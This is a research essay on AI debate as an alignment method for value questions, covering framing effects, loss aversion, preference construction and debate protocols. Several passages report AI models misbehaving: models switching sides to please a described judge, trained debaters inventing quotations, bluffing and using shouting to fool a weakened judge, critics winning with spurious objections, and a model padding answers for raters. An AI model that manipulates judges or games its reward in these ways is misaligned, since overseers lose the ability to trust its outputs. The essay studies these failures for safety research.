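| Anchoring | Earlier information reappears at different places in the argument | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Flawed reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Longer speeches with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
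| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined result is statistically significant. Few judges saw any one device, so the experiment could not show that each one works or that some work better than others.

The first speaker won 67% of the time when it used the manipulative rhetoric and 50% of the time when its opponent did. Switching which side uses the rhetoric therefore changes the first speaker's win rate by about 17 points. The reported shift of 8.6 points is half of that gap and so understates the effect. The full gap is not far below the 22-point average for problems like the disease problem, even though these judges also heard an opponent who could reply.

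Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, because Liu and colleagues selected their manipulated debates for success. They first tried each one on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. The result is therefore a poor estimate of jargon's average effect, but a reasonable guide to trained debaters, because training also selects for what works.

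The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. But the same side spoke first in every version of a given story, so the two stories where the culprit's accuser went first may have been easier. The judges' general lean toward the first speaker may also be due to differences between the stories.

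Recognizing the manipulation might protect a judge. The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence did better than other judges who explained their verdict (77% against 46%), but a debate about the town's plans has no physical evidence to show how much clean air should count.

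Liu and colleagues showed that an honest opponent does not automatically cancel the effect of one-sided rhetoric. Only one side used rhetoric in each debate, whereas self-play would teach it to both, so their results do not show what happens when both debaters choose their best frames. Some of the devices were also not frames in the strict sense, because the longer speeches contained an additional reason and the fallacies changed the argument.

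### Debates on subjective questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used questions without an answer key. They started with 300, mostly moral dilemmas, along with a few broader disputes such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four AI models answered each question five times, then a paraphrased version. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its usual answer.

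More than half of the questions failed this test. Some answers may have changed at random, but the high failure rate suggests that wording often affects AI models' answers to value questions. The debates covered only the questions that passed, where wording was least likely to matter.

Before the sequential debates and the consultancies, a model read a description of the judge, written to clash with its own view, and could then choose which side to defend. In one case, the model put duty ahead of retribution, and the judge was described as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that such a judge would favor, but rarely switched when they read no description.

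Having an opponent did not reliably discourage switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 switched more often in debate. Switching is not always a fault. For example, a traveler who loves heat should hear a case for Bali, even if the model would choose somewhere else. Switching is more worrying on a moral question, where the user may want to know whether their inclination is right.

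The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned personality and followed an instruction to be objective, so the experiment did not test whether pleasing the judge works.

The format of the debate affected who won. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. That speaker could answer everything the first had said and also gave the final speech. In the other format, both debaters wrote each round's speech at the same time, so the researchers could present the speeches in either order and average the results.

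Models also won more often when they defended the side they had favored beforehand. The researchers took this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge may instead have already agreed with the debaters, since language models learn from similar text, but the researchers did not measure its views in advance. When a different model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments, it rated those for the side a debater had *not* favored as clearer and more relevant, so something other than the rated quality of the arguments was influencing the verdicts.

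### A settled judge or a consistent bias

The judge in the 2025 experiment usually reached the same verdict on a scenario, whichever models were debating:

| Format | Verdicts per scenario | Agreement | Agreement expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

In the last column, agreement is assumed to mean the share of verdicts for the more popular side, which exceeds 50% even when verdicts are random. By this standard, the judge's verdicts were far from random, and they were more stable when there was an opponent. The researchers concluded that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

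A settled view would produce this pattern, but so could a dilemma in which one side is easier to defend, whoever defends it. The judge could also be responding consistently to how the scenario is worded, like the resident who picks P nine times out of ten when starting from P. Repeating a debate about the same scenario cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers used paraphrases to test the debaters, but not the judge.

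*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of a bias. The researchers collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five AI models answered the questions directly and could call a question debatable. The models also judged three-round debates on the same questions and could declare a tie.

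The models were much less neutral as judges. On moral dilemmas, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the neutral option 57 percentage points less often when it judged a debate than when it answered directly. The drop was 53 points for GPT-4o but only 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. How often a judge declared a tie depended heavily on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters:

| Judge | Share of ties, depending on which model debated |
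|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8% to 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% to 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% to 38% |
| GPT-4o | 33% to 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% to 65% |

The results look more like a failure of procedure invariance than like consistent judgment, with a model leaning toward neutrality when asked for an answer and toward taking sides when asked for a winner. A judge can think, without contradiction, that a question is open and that one side argued it better, but we would then expect the number of ties to depend on who was arguing.

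Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declared the fewest ties, was also the judge in the 2025 Carro experiment. Both sets of questions drew on the same collection of moral dilemmas. Its verdicts may therefore have been stable largely because it was asked to pick a winner. This is not conclusive, because the share of ties can stay steady even if the winning side changes.

AI judges were even less neutral on matters of taste when they compared two short answers without a debate than when they judged a debate. Radharapu and colleagues also found that, on questions with recorded human answers, including the moral dilemmas, the judges that took sides most consistently matched the divided human answers least well. Consistency is therefore a poor reason to use an AI judge in place of people who disagree.

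### Framing in AI judges

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested an AI decision model called Jev on a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Jev took the certain option all 500 times when the wording described gains. When the wording described losses, Jev took the gamble only 15 times in 500, and the gamble came first in all 15. In an edited version of the problem, Jev took the certain option all 1,000 times.

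Framing barely changed Jev's choices, but it did change the probabilities Jev gave for each option. In the edited version, the loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by an average of 10.7 points, whereas people usually take more risks when they read about losses. Researchers who record only an AI judge's verdicts could therefore miss a large framing effect, which would matter if developers used the probabilities as a training signal.

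*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) is a broader test that uses about 115,000 pairs of requests based on controversies described on Wikipedia. One request might ask a model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers overall, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of development. A second model scored how well the two answers agreed, from 0 (complete contradiction) to 100 (complete agreement).

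Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest among the chat models, at 68.8, and GPT-5's chat version scored 19.5. This suggests that Haiku holds some stable positions, but it refused 30% of the requests, and the scoring counted a pair of refusals as agreement. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model that argues both sides on request may be following instructions without changing its view, as debaters have to do. Gupta and colleagues tested written answers, so their scores are only indirect evidence about how a model would judge a debate.

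### What debaters learn during training

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which devices to use, but debaters can also discover such devices in training. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to win by writing at length. Later in the same project, the researchers weakened the AI judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, and the judge often believed it. The critic invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and added bold type and capital letters.

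Giving the solver a chance to reply improved the verdicts and made the solver almost as accurate as in ordinary debates with the stronger judge. But the solver's style got worse, as it learned to use capitals and accusations too. An opponent can thus improve verdicts even while both sides become more manipulative. On a mathematics problem, the judge can check an invented quotation against the solution, but it has no similar way to check a debater who calls cleaner air a loss for household budgets.

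Instructions did little to restrain the debaters. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, but training for reward led them to solve the problems correctly anyway. That is good when the judge rewards correct answers, but it also suggests that debaters told to describe both of the town's plans neutrally would soon stop doing so if slanted descriptions won more debates.

Two further results are relevant to value questions. In a test without debate, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it scored one, because the judge favored solutions for reasons other than correctness. Debates on value questions also usually ask the judge to compare two answers. In another test, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The critic was slow to learn to persuade the judge,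 even though the same model quickly learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, on easier mathematics problems. Debate made the solver's answers more accurate during training, even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections. On a value question, researchers would see only the judge's verdicts, the part of the process that the critic had learned to exploit.

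### The missing experiment

None of these experiments had people judge debates on value questions while varying the frame. Liu and colleagues varied the presentation for human judges, but used mysteries with correct solutions rather than value questions. The 2025 Carro experiment used value questions, but with an AI judge and no competing frames. A brief literature search found no study that combines human judges, value questions and varied frames, though one may exist.

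The town's two plans could serve as material. An experiment might run as follows:

1. **Test for existing preferences.** Before any debate, some participants choose between the plans in two sessions, with the wording varied, to separate stable preferences from constructed or random ones. Other participants skip this step, in case answering creates a preference.
2. **Write the frames.** For each plan, the researchers write a neutral speech and a speech that treats the plan as the reference point. Both contain the same facts.
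3. **Assign the debates at random.** Some judges hear a single debater, with or without the frame. Others hear a debate in which neither side, one side or both sides use a frame. Each debate runs in both speaking orders.
4. **Ask twice.** Judges give a verdict immediately and choose again two weeks later, with neutral wording. The delay matters because *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on 53 people's moral judgments had grown two weeks later.

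It is hard to change how a dilemma is framed without also changing its facts. *Framing Matters* (2026) describes frames that appeal to a value such as security, use vivid language or stress the long term, while supposedly keeping the relevant facts the same. In one example, the original dilemma is whether to sacrifice a child, which *could* prevent a disaster that *might* end civilization. The framed version calls the disaster certain and the sacrifice a guaranteed solution. This changes the odds as well as the description, so a reader could reasonably change their answer. A separate group of people should therefore check that each pair of speeches implies the same outcomes.

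The main result would be how much of a frame's effect remains when the debater faces an opponent. Suppose a frame raises support for P from 50% to 72% when one debater argues alone. If it raises support only to 52% in a debate, the opponent has canceled nearly all of the effect; if it raises support to 61%, half remains. Debates in which both sides use frames would show what happens when self-play has taught each side its most effective frame.

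The experiment would be affordable. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a 17-point effect takes about 270 judges, fewer than Liu and colleagues recruited. Showing that an opponent halves a 22-point effect takes about 2,600 judges, split between four conditions. Paying them the $4.50 base payment that Liu and colleagues offered would cost about $12,000. Comparing people with and without a stable preference would take more judges.

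Scripted speeches cannot show whether debaters would find these frames on their own. To test that, researchers would have to train debaters on value questions. Such training takes far more verdicts than people can easily supply, so researchers would probably use an AI judge and then test the debaters on people. If the AI judge responded to losses as Jev did in the edited problem, the debaters could learn frames that push people away from the debater's side. The experiment would then underestimate how much debaters trained against human judges could sway people.

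## Whether there is a preference to uncover

Even if such an experiment showed that a frame moves residents from Q to P despite an opponent's reply, it would not show whether the frame had led them away from something they wanted or whether they had wanted nothing definite until someone asked. Economists and psychologists have argued about this for decades, and the answer affects whether a debate on a value question has a right answer to find.

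### Preferences that people discover

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have preferences but need practice to find out what they are. On this view, a first answer to an unfamiliar question is a poor guide to what someone wants. Their answers should settle with experience, and the preference is whatever they settle on.

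The best evidence that people have a preference to uncover is that preference reversals between gambles disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and penalties for inconsistency. If people give up a pattern of choices once they see what it costs them, the pattern looks like a mistake. But a penalty for inconsistency can teach people to stick to one ranking whether or not they had it before. Ariely and colleagues had small groups bid on how much they would accept to hear unpleasant sounds. Each group's bids converged with practice, but groups that started with a higher arbitrary anchor converged on a higher price.

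In an earlier paper, *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott acknowledged that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice he was defending. He wrote that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. He also noted that experimenters use the theory to induce preferences. For example, they can promise to pay a participant $5 for a token, which gives the participant a reason to value it at $5. Markets built this way can show that people learn to act on a preference, but the experimenter supplied that preference.

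*Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (Simonson, 2007) accepts that context often influences preferences, but argues that much of the evidence shows only that people find absolute amounts and trade-offs hard to judge, and so rely on whatever comparison is available. Hsee's students, who couldn't tell whether 20,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary, fit this description. Simonson thought people also have inherent preferences, meaning that they are receptive to some things and not to others, including things that don't exist yet. These preferences matter most when people experience the thing itself, as when a shopper who had no idea whether they wanted a "medium" pillow sleeps badly on it.

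If that is correct, a debate over whether to visit Alaska or Bali can have a right answer even when the traveler has no opinion, because the traveler might enjoy one trip more than the other. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replied that context can influence the experience as well as the prediction, so experience is not a neutral check. It also called the idea of an inherent preference unclear and recommended studying the conditions that make preferences stable. *The Synthesis of Preference*, another commentary, lists the origin of "dormant" inherent preferences among the questions Simonson wanted researchers to explore. A dormant preference is hard to test for because no choice a person makes today would count as evidence against it.

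### Questions that may have no answer yet

In the 1991 paper "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two assumptions about people's values. One is that people have worked out their values on most questions, so a researcher only has to ask clearly. The other is that people have a few basic values, such as caring about health and not wasting money, and must infer what these imply for a particular question. The less familiar the question, the more they have to infer, and their basic values may not be precise enough to settle it. Fischhoff also allowed for positions in between, where people have stable views about parts of a question.

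Walasek and Brown (2023) give a reason to think the inference may fail. Suppose clean air and money cannot be measured on a common scale. A resident can then rank the plans on each attribute but cannot add up the scores. Combining these rankings is mathematically the same problem as combining voters' ballots, so Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. Under this theorem, no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent overall ranking while also meeting a few modest conditions, such as not letting a single attribute always decide the result.

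To see how this could affect a debate, add a third plan, R, and a third attribute:

| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | P | Q | R |
| Household budgets | Q | R | P |
| Quiet streets | R | P | Q |

Suppose the resident prefers whichever plan is better on more attributes. P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each time by two attributes to one. If one debater names a plan first, the other can always name a plan that beats it. Each verdict would look clear, and the resident would give it again next month, but there is no best plan for the debate to find. This can happen even if the resident is not susceptible to framing.

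Few people are this unable to compare options, however. Almost anyone would refuse to give up their house for slightly cleaner air. In the original choice, plan P has five more points for clean air and plan Q has six more for household budgets. If gains and losses count equally, P is better when a point of clean air is worth more than 1.2 points of household budgets. A resident who is sure only that a point of clean air is worth between 0.5 and 1 points of household budgets already has a definite preference for Q, while one who is sure only that it is worth between 1 and 2 has no definite preference. Whether there is a preference to uncover can therefore depend on how close the options are, as well as on how much the resident has thought about them.

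### Two meanings of "constructed"

Warren, McGraw and Van Boven argue in *Values and preferences* (2011) that part of this dispute is about what "constructed" means. If a constructed preference is one that changes with context, all preferences are constructed, because context influences nearly every part of a judgment, including the person's goals at the time. If it is one that a person calculates while choosing, many preferences are constructed to some degree. How much people calculate depends on their goals, their experience and the limits on their thinking.

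A preference can be constructed in the sense that someone forms it during a debate, yet hardly depend on how the debate was framed. Most people have to calculate 17 × 24, but everyone who does it correctly gets 408. Similarly, a resident might realize for the first time during a debate that household budgets matter more to them than clean air, and might have reached the same view from any starting point. The debate would then have helped them work out a preference that their values already implied. Forming preferences during a debate is therefore a problem only when a different frame would have led judges to different ones.

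### When a frame gives a reason

Some philosophers and psychologists think responding to a frame can be reasonable. In 2006, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that two logically equivalent descriptions can still tell a listener different things, because speakers choose their words for a reason. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that someone has been drinking from it. Sher and McKenzie called this information leakage. If a doctor describes an operation in terms of survival rather than deaths, the patient may be right to infer that the doctor recommends it.

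This defense is much weaker in a debate, where the judge knows that each debater is trying to win. When P's debater calls Q a loss of clean air, the judge learns little from the wording except which side the debater is on. A judge who reacts as if a candid doctor had chosen the words is making a mistake, though the same reaction would often be sensible in ordinary conversation.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez went further in his 2020 book *Frame It Again*, arguing that frames can matter to a rational person who has nothing left to learn. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will to failing his army, and failing his army to murdering his daughter, although he knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. The first description gives a real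 reason for the act, and the second a real reason against it. Bermúdez argues that a person facing a hard choice should consider an option under both descriptions, and may rationally value it differently under each.

Bermúdez's argument suits the town's debate better than the disease problem. "Children will breathe cleaner air" and "pensioners will pay more" can both be true of P, and the first is a reason for it while the second is a reason against it. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same result, so it is harder to see what reason one gives that the other doesn't. His view also supports letting both debaters speak, since a judge who hears only one frame misses a reason. But hearing both frames does not settle the verdict, just as it does not settle whether Agamemnon should sail.

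### The rational self beneath the errors

If only some answers are mistakes, we might hope to remove them and see which preference remains. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* takes this approach by defining alignment in terms of reflective equilibrium, the answer a person would give if they were fully informed, unhurried and unbiased. Many behavioral economists similarly define a person's welfare by what the person would choose with full information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control.

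In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that this definition assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose consistent preferences become visible once the errors are gone. They saw no psychological evidence for such an agent. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the display, and thinks either is a fine lunch. Even complete information about both foods, perfect reasoning and perfect self-control would not imply that the customer should want one more than the other. They may still want whichever is at the front, without having made any error.

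The argument applies with some force to reflective equilibrium. Take the loss-averse resident who prefers P when starting from P and Q when starting from Q. More facts will not help, because both debaters already agree on the scores. More time lets the resident see that their answer depends on the starting point, but does not tell them which starting point to use. That leaves the removal of biases. If loss aversion is a bias, Q wins by 15 points to 14. If it is part of what the resident values, the answer still depends on the starting point. Whether to call it a bias is itself a value question, so the definition cannot settle the debate until someone has settled part of it already. (Some economists, including Bernheim and Rangel, avoid having to list biases by relying on choices that agree across frames.)

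*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* anticipated some of this criticism. It quotes Sugden's complaint that a human being is not a perfectly rational entity inside "an error-prone psychological shell", and adds that moral judgments come from many areas of the brain and that reasoning plays a limited part in them. Irving and Askell still believed that the concept of a right answer is meaningful even when people cannot give that answer. They did not expect reflection to remove all disagreement between people, and where it remains they proposed choosing an action that is reasonable under either view. This could also suit one person who might reach either of two views after reflection.

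Reflection can still be useful despite this criticism, because in many cases people recognize an error by their own standards. Nobody would defend offering more for a keyboard because their social security number ends in 95. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined results of two pairs of bets, everyone chose the better combination. Reflection works well in these cases because people already agree about what should not matter.

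Irving later described a more modest goal in an interview for the Clearer Thinking podcast, *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024). He said that AI systems should follow what people want on reflection, which need not mean removing emotion or intuition. Someone can think for a while and decide that their first reaction was correct. But he did not want reflection to continue until further thought changes nothing. He preferred to "go a little ways and then stop", because long chains of reasoning are harder to check and likely to run into strange errors. When the host suggested an assistant that questions a snarky message before someone sends it, Irving said that he would definitely want one and would immediately see the point if it objected to one of his own emails.

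This goal does not depend on a distant end point that may not exist, but it makes the stopping point important. In the town's debate, the judge who averages over all the statements so far would choose P after three statements and Q after four. The email is an easier case because the writer already has a settled view about insulting colleagues, whereas a newcomer has no such view about clean air.

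### Whether constructed preferences last

If a debate creates a preference, the judge may not keep it. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) had 28 students rate features of jobs, such as a short commute or a private office, before they knew which jobs were on offer. The students then chose between two jobs. One had an 18-minute commute and a private office, and the other had a 35-minute commute and a cubicle but better pay and more vacation. They rated the features again right after choosing and a week later.

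After choosing, the students rated the features of their chosen job more favorably, and those of the other job less favorably, than they had before. A week later, the ratings were no longer significantly different from the original ones. The students had also stated how much weight each feature deserved, on a scale from 0 to 8:

| When students answered | Features that favored their choice | Features that counted against it | Gap |
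|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the jobs | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Right after choosing | 5.9 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| A week later | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

More than two-thirds of the gap had closed, but mostly because the favorable features lost weight. The students still gave their job's drawbacks less weight than at the start. This matters for value questions, which are largely about weights. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the ratings returned to about their original level within 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers, all except the group that chose the better-paid job from the first pair.

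Simon and colleagues think people temporarily exaggerate the difference between options so they can decide with confidence. The changes strengthened the students' existing leanings without reversing them. By contrast, the false answers in the choice-blindness experiments moved people toward the opposite of their original views, and some of the movement lasted a week. The difference may be that many of those participants had argued for the false answers, whereas the students choosing jobs had not argued for anything and soon learned that both jobs were gone. A debate supplies arguments, so part of its effect could last. Simon and colleagues also expected more lasting changes when the features are unfamiliar or when people keep returning to the decision. Both are likely for a newcomer who will pay for the town's plan every month.

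Preferences can also become more stable with practice, but confidence is a poor sign that this has happened. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, had 84 students earn points by listening to unpleasant sounds. Some students began with easy choices, in which the two sounds were equally loud and long but one earned fewer points. Others began with hard choices, in which they had to trade points against loudness and length. All the students then made 45 choices between new sounds and rated those sounds afterward.

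The students who began with easy choices were the most sure of their preferences, and those who began with hard ones were the least sure. Yet Hoeffler and Ariely concluded that hard choices made preferences more consistent with the final ratings. The evidence for greater consistency is weaker than the evidence on confidence, because the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of mismatches. In another experiment, 39 students made 12 choices, each from a set of three microwave ovens. The share of choices that conflicted with the students' later ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second, so practice helped. But choosing at random would give about 67%, so the students were still far from having a fixed ranking.

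A debater has an incentive to make a choice look easy. If P's debater persuades the newcomer that P is better in every way that matters, the newcomer may feel sure of a preference that would change if the options were described differently. The newcomer might learn more about what they want from a debate that leaves them uneasy about the trade-off.

Hoeffler and Ariely also distinguished learning one's preferences from acquiring a taste. Many people dislike their first beer, start with light and sweet ones, and come to prefer bitter ones. Their preferences end up stable but different from the ones they began with. This is a problem for Plott's hypothesis, because someone who watches a person's choices settle down cannot tell from that alone whether the person discovered a preference or developed a new one.

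### When shaping a verdict is legitimate

If the newcomer has no preference beforehand, any debate that persuades them will help to create one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems cannot avoid influencing what people want, and that such influence is not bad in itself. They propose to regulate it instead. Their model tracks the state of the world, a person's preferences and the person's beliefs. At each step, all three can change in response to what the AI system does and to how designers have set up the interaction. A system may try to make the person better off only in ways that meet five constraints:

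| Constraint | What it requires | Difficulty in the town's debate |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the person's wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit | Playing down the losing plan's merits also reduces conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | The person approves of what happened, judged by their preferences at the end | The debate helped to form those preferences |
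| Bounded influence | Preferences do not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been | A small move can reverse a close verdict |
| Epistemic integrity | Beliefs that affect preferences do not become less accurate | A frame can work without changing any factual belief |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The system keeps the person's options open when their preferences are unclear | The town may have to choose a plan anyway |

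Endorsement on reflection is the most natural test, but opposite verdicts can both pass it. Suppose the newcomer chooses P, the town adopts it, and the newcomer gets used to the cleaner air. A switch to Q would then feel like a net loss of 5.25 points by the earlier calculation, so the newcomer endorses the verdict. If the town had adopted Q instead, a switch to P would feel like a net loss of 8.5, and the newcomer would endorse that verdict too. The test can detect a choice that people come to regret, but it can't determine which of two acceptable choices the debate should have produced.

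Stability over time has a similar weakness, since the newcomer could hold either preference for years. Requiring stability can also rule out good changes of mind, as when a resident who chose Q has a child with asthma and switches to P. Instability is most informative when nothing relevant has changed, as with the students whose ratings of the same jobs shifted back within minutes.

Limits on influence depend on a baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in a classroom, the baseline could be a human tutor's influence. In the town's debate, it could be a judge who gives both reference points equal weight, in which case Q leads by about 1.6 points. P's debater can reverse this by raising the weight on P's reference point from 50% to 62%. A limit strict enough to prevent such a small change would also prevent a good argument from changing the judge's mind.

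A ban on manipulation can apply even to a newcomer who would endorse either result, because it concerns how the debate was conducted. False claims and invented quotations clearly break it. One possible test for a true statement in a favorable frame is whether it would still persuade the judge after someone explained why the debater chose that frame and offered the opposing one. A resident who moved to the town for its air may reply that losing the air really would be a loss, while another may realize that only the wording made it feel like one. But people may not be able to tell which reaction is theirs, since philosophers who knew about framing effects seemed as susceptible to them as other philosophers. So the test is better at exposing tricks that judges can recognize than at showing that no trick affected the verdict.

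Irving defends debate by comparing it with the alternatives. When the host of Clearer Thinking worried that debaters would learn to make judges feel like bad people for disagreeing, Irving replied that a model trained directly on human ratings can already learn such tricks. An early OpenAI model with a word limit learned to use as many words as it could, and longer words, because raters thought they sounded intelligent. If the models are equally capable, he expects debate to be an improvement because an opponent can object. This defense is reasonable for tricks that an opponent can point out, but less convincing when both sides use frames and neither gains by exposing them.

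Kanwal and Tran concede that other constraints are possible, and that someone must still decide which changes in preferences count as improvements. They describe how Carroll and colleagues tried to avoid that decision by accepting a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and often few other policies do. If the town already has P, it keeps P because a resident who starts from P would object to Q, and the same reasoning keeps Q in place if the town already has Q.

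## Protocols that test a verdict across frames, orders and judges

Designers can test whether a resident's starting point changes the verdict, even if nobody can say which starting point the resident ought to use. They can repeat a debate with one thing changed, such as the speaking order, the reference point or the judge, and compare the verdicts.

### Swapping the speaking order

A fixed speaking order may favor one side, and Irving and colleagues suggested three remedies in 2018. One is for both debaters to write each statement at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. This gives both sides the same rules, but may make the game noisier or harder to learn. Debaters can no longer look for the best reply to what the other has just said, so their best strategy may be to vary unpredictably, as in rock, paper, scissors. Both closing statements also go unanswered, instead of only the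 last speaker's.

Even when debaters write their statements simultaneously, the judge has to read one before the other. Carro and colleagues (2026) therefore presented the simultaneous statements in both orders, so 100 topics produced 200 debates. With only one order, a judge who keeps the first reference point would choose whichever of the town's plans came first on the page.

Another remedy is to hold two debates, so that each debater speaks first once. Irving and colleagues had in mind one judge who would read both debates and decide which agent did better overall. That doubles the judge's reading and creates a new order effect on value questions, because a judge who settled on a reference point in the first debate could carry it into the second. Using a different judge for each debate avoids this order effect.

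In the town's debate, judges who keep the first reference point would then split, one for P and one for Q, and so would judges who adopt the latest one. Judges who weigh both reference points equally would choose Q in both orders. If the judges split, the order may have decided the result, but a single split is weak evidence. A resident who prefers Q but picks it only 70% of the time would choose differently in the two orders 42% of the time by chance, so designers need several judges for each order.

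The third remedy comes from Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points as compensation. A debate could do the same if judges gave scores instead of naming a winner, though Irving and colleagues were unsure how to ask for such scores. They noted that win rates could serve as scores if verdicts are noisy enough compared with the first speaker's advantage. But extra points correct only the average advantage. If half of the judges keep the first reference point and half adopt the latest, the order still decides every verdict, even though neither speaker has an advantage on average.

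Giving both debaters the same word limit is another kind of symmetry. Kenton and colleagues tested limits of up to 150 words and noted that such limits leave a critic less room to explain subtle errors. On a value question, this could favor the debater who states a frame over the one who challenges it. "Q gives up half of the clean air" takes eight words, but explaining why that is only one way to see the choice takes many more.

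None of these remedies affects an argument that persuades judges in either position. If a description of one child with asthma sways judges both when it comes first and when it comes last, the two verdicts will agree on P, and swapping the order will make the result look more reliable than it is.

### Averaging over reference points

Designers could also swap the reference points. They would ask some residents to consider moving from P to Q and others to consider moving from Q to P, and have everyone rate how much better or worse the move would be. In the two-plan example, where a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain, Q's margin over P is −5.25 when residents start from P and +8.5 when they start from Q. The average is +1.625, so Q wins, as it does by 1 point without loss aversion.

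This agreement isn't a coincidence. If a loss counts λ times as much as a gain, Q's margin is 6 − 5λ when P is the reference point and 6λ − 5 when Q is. The average is:

(1 + λ)/2 × (6 − 5)

The first factor is always positive, so the average always favors the same plan as a simple count of points. Averaging therefore removes the effect of loss aversion on the verdict without requiring any resident to correct for it. This is an advantage if loss aversion is a bias, but it leaves out part of what a resident values if loss aversion belongs to those values, as it may for someone who chose their home for the air.

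The agreement also depends on both kinds of loss having the same multiplier. Suppose residents count lost clean air 2.5 times and lost income 1.5 times. Q's margins become −6.5 and +4, which average −1.25, so P wins. Averaging also requires ratings of preference strength, because verdicts alone would give each plan one vote. People may weight features differently when they rate than when they choose, so the protocol replaces one framing problem with a different, milder one.

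Averaging can't settle a disagreement about how much clean air matters in the first place. Let clean air have weight *a* and household budgets the remaining weight, 1 − *a*. Without loss aversion, Q's margin is:

6(1 − *a*) − 5*a* = 6 − 11*a*

This changes sign at *a* = 0.545. Below that, Q is better, and above it, P is. Averaging over reference points multiplies the margin by 1.625 but leaves the crossing point where it was. With loss aversion, the crossing point is 0.348 for a resident who starts from P and 0.730 for one who starts from Q:

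| Weight on clean air | Starting from P | Starting from Q | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.348 | Q | Q | Q |
| 0.348 to 0.545 | P | Q | Q |
| 0.545 to 0.730 | P | Q | P |
| Above 0.730 | P | P | P |

A debater who can no longer win by choosing the reference point can still argue about the weight. Moving a resident's weight from 0.50 to 0.55 is enough to reverse the average, and a vivid example could cause that shift as easily as a good reason.

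### Verdicts that hold under every frame

In two rows of the table, both starting points lead to the same plan. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that welfare judgments should rely on agreement of this kind. Under their rule, one option beats another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, under any frame. A debate that follows the rule gives a frame-robust verdict, one that stays the same under every frame in a stated set. The designers supply the two plans and the set of frames, and the result is P, Q or no verdict.

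If the set contains only the two reference points, residents with a weight below 0.348 get Q, those above 0.730 get P, and everyone in between gets no verdict. If residents' weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 38% of residents would get no verdict. This is less decisive than averaging, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether loss aversion is a bias.

The rule also prevents the circle that appeared when the town had a third plan, R, and the resident preferred P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. The resident has to pick something when all three are on offer. If they pick P, then R does not beat P, because the resident chose P when R was available. P still beats Q and Q still beats R, so P is the only plan that nothing beats. In general, the rule can't produce a circle, because every option in the circle would lose to another. The resident could then choose none of them when all were on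 offer, but they have to choose one.

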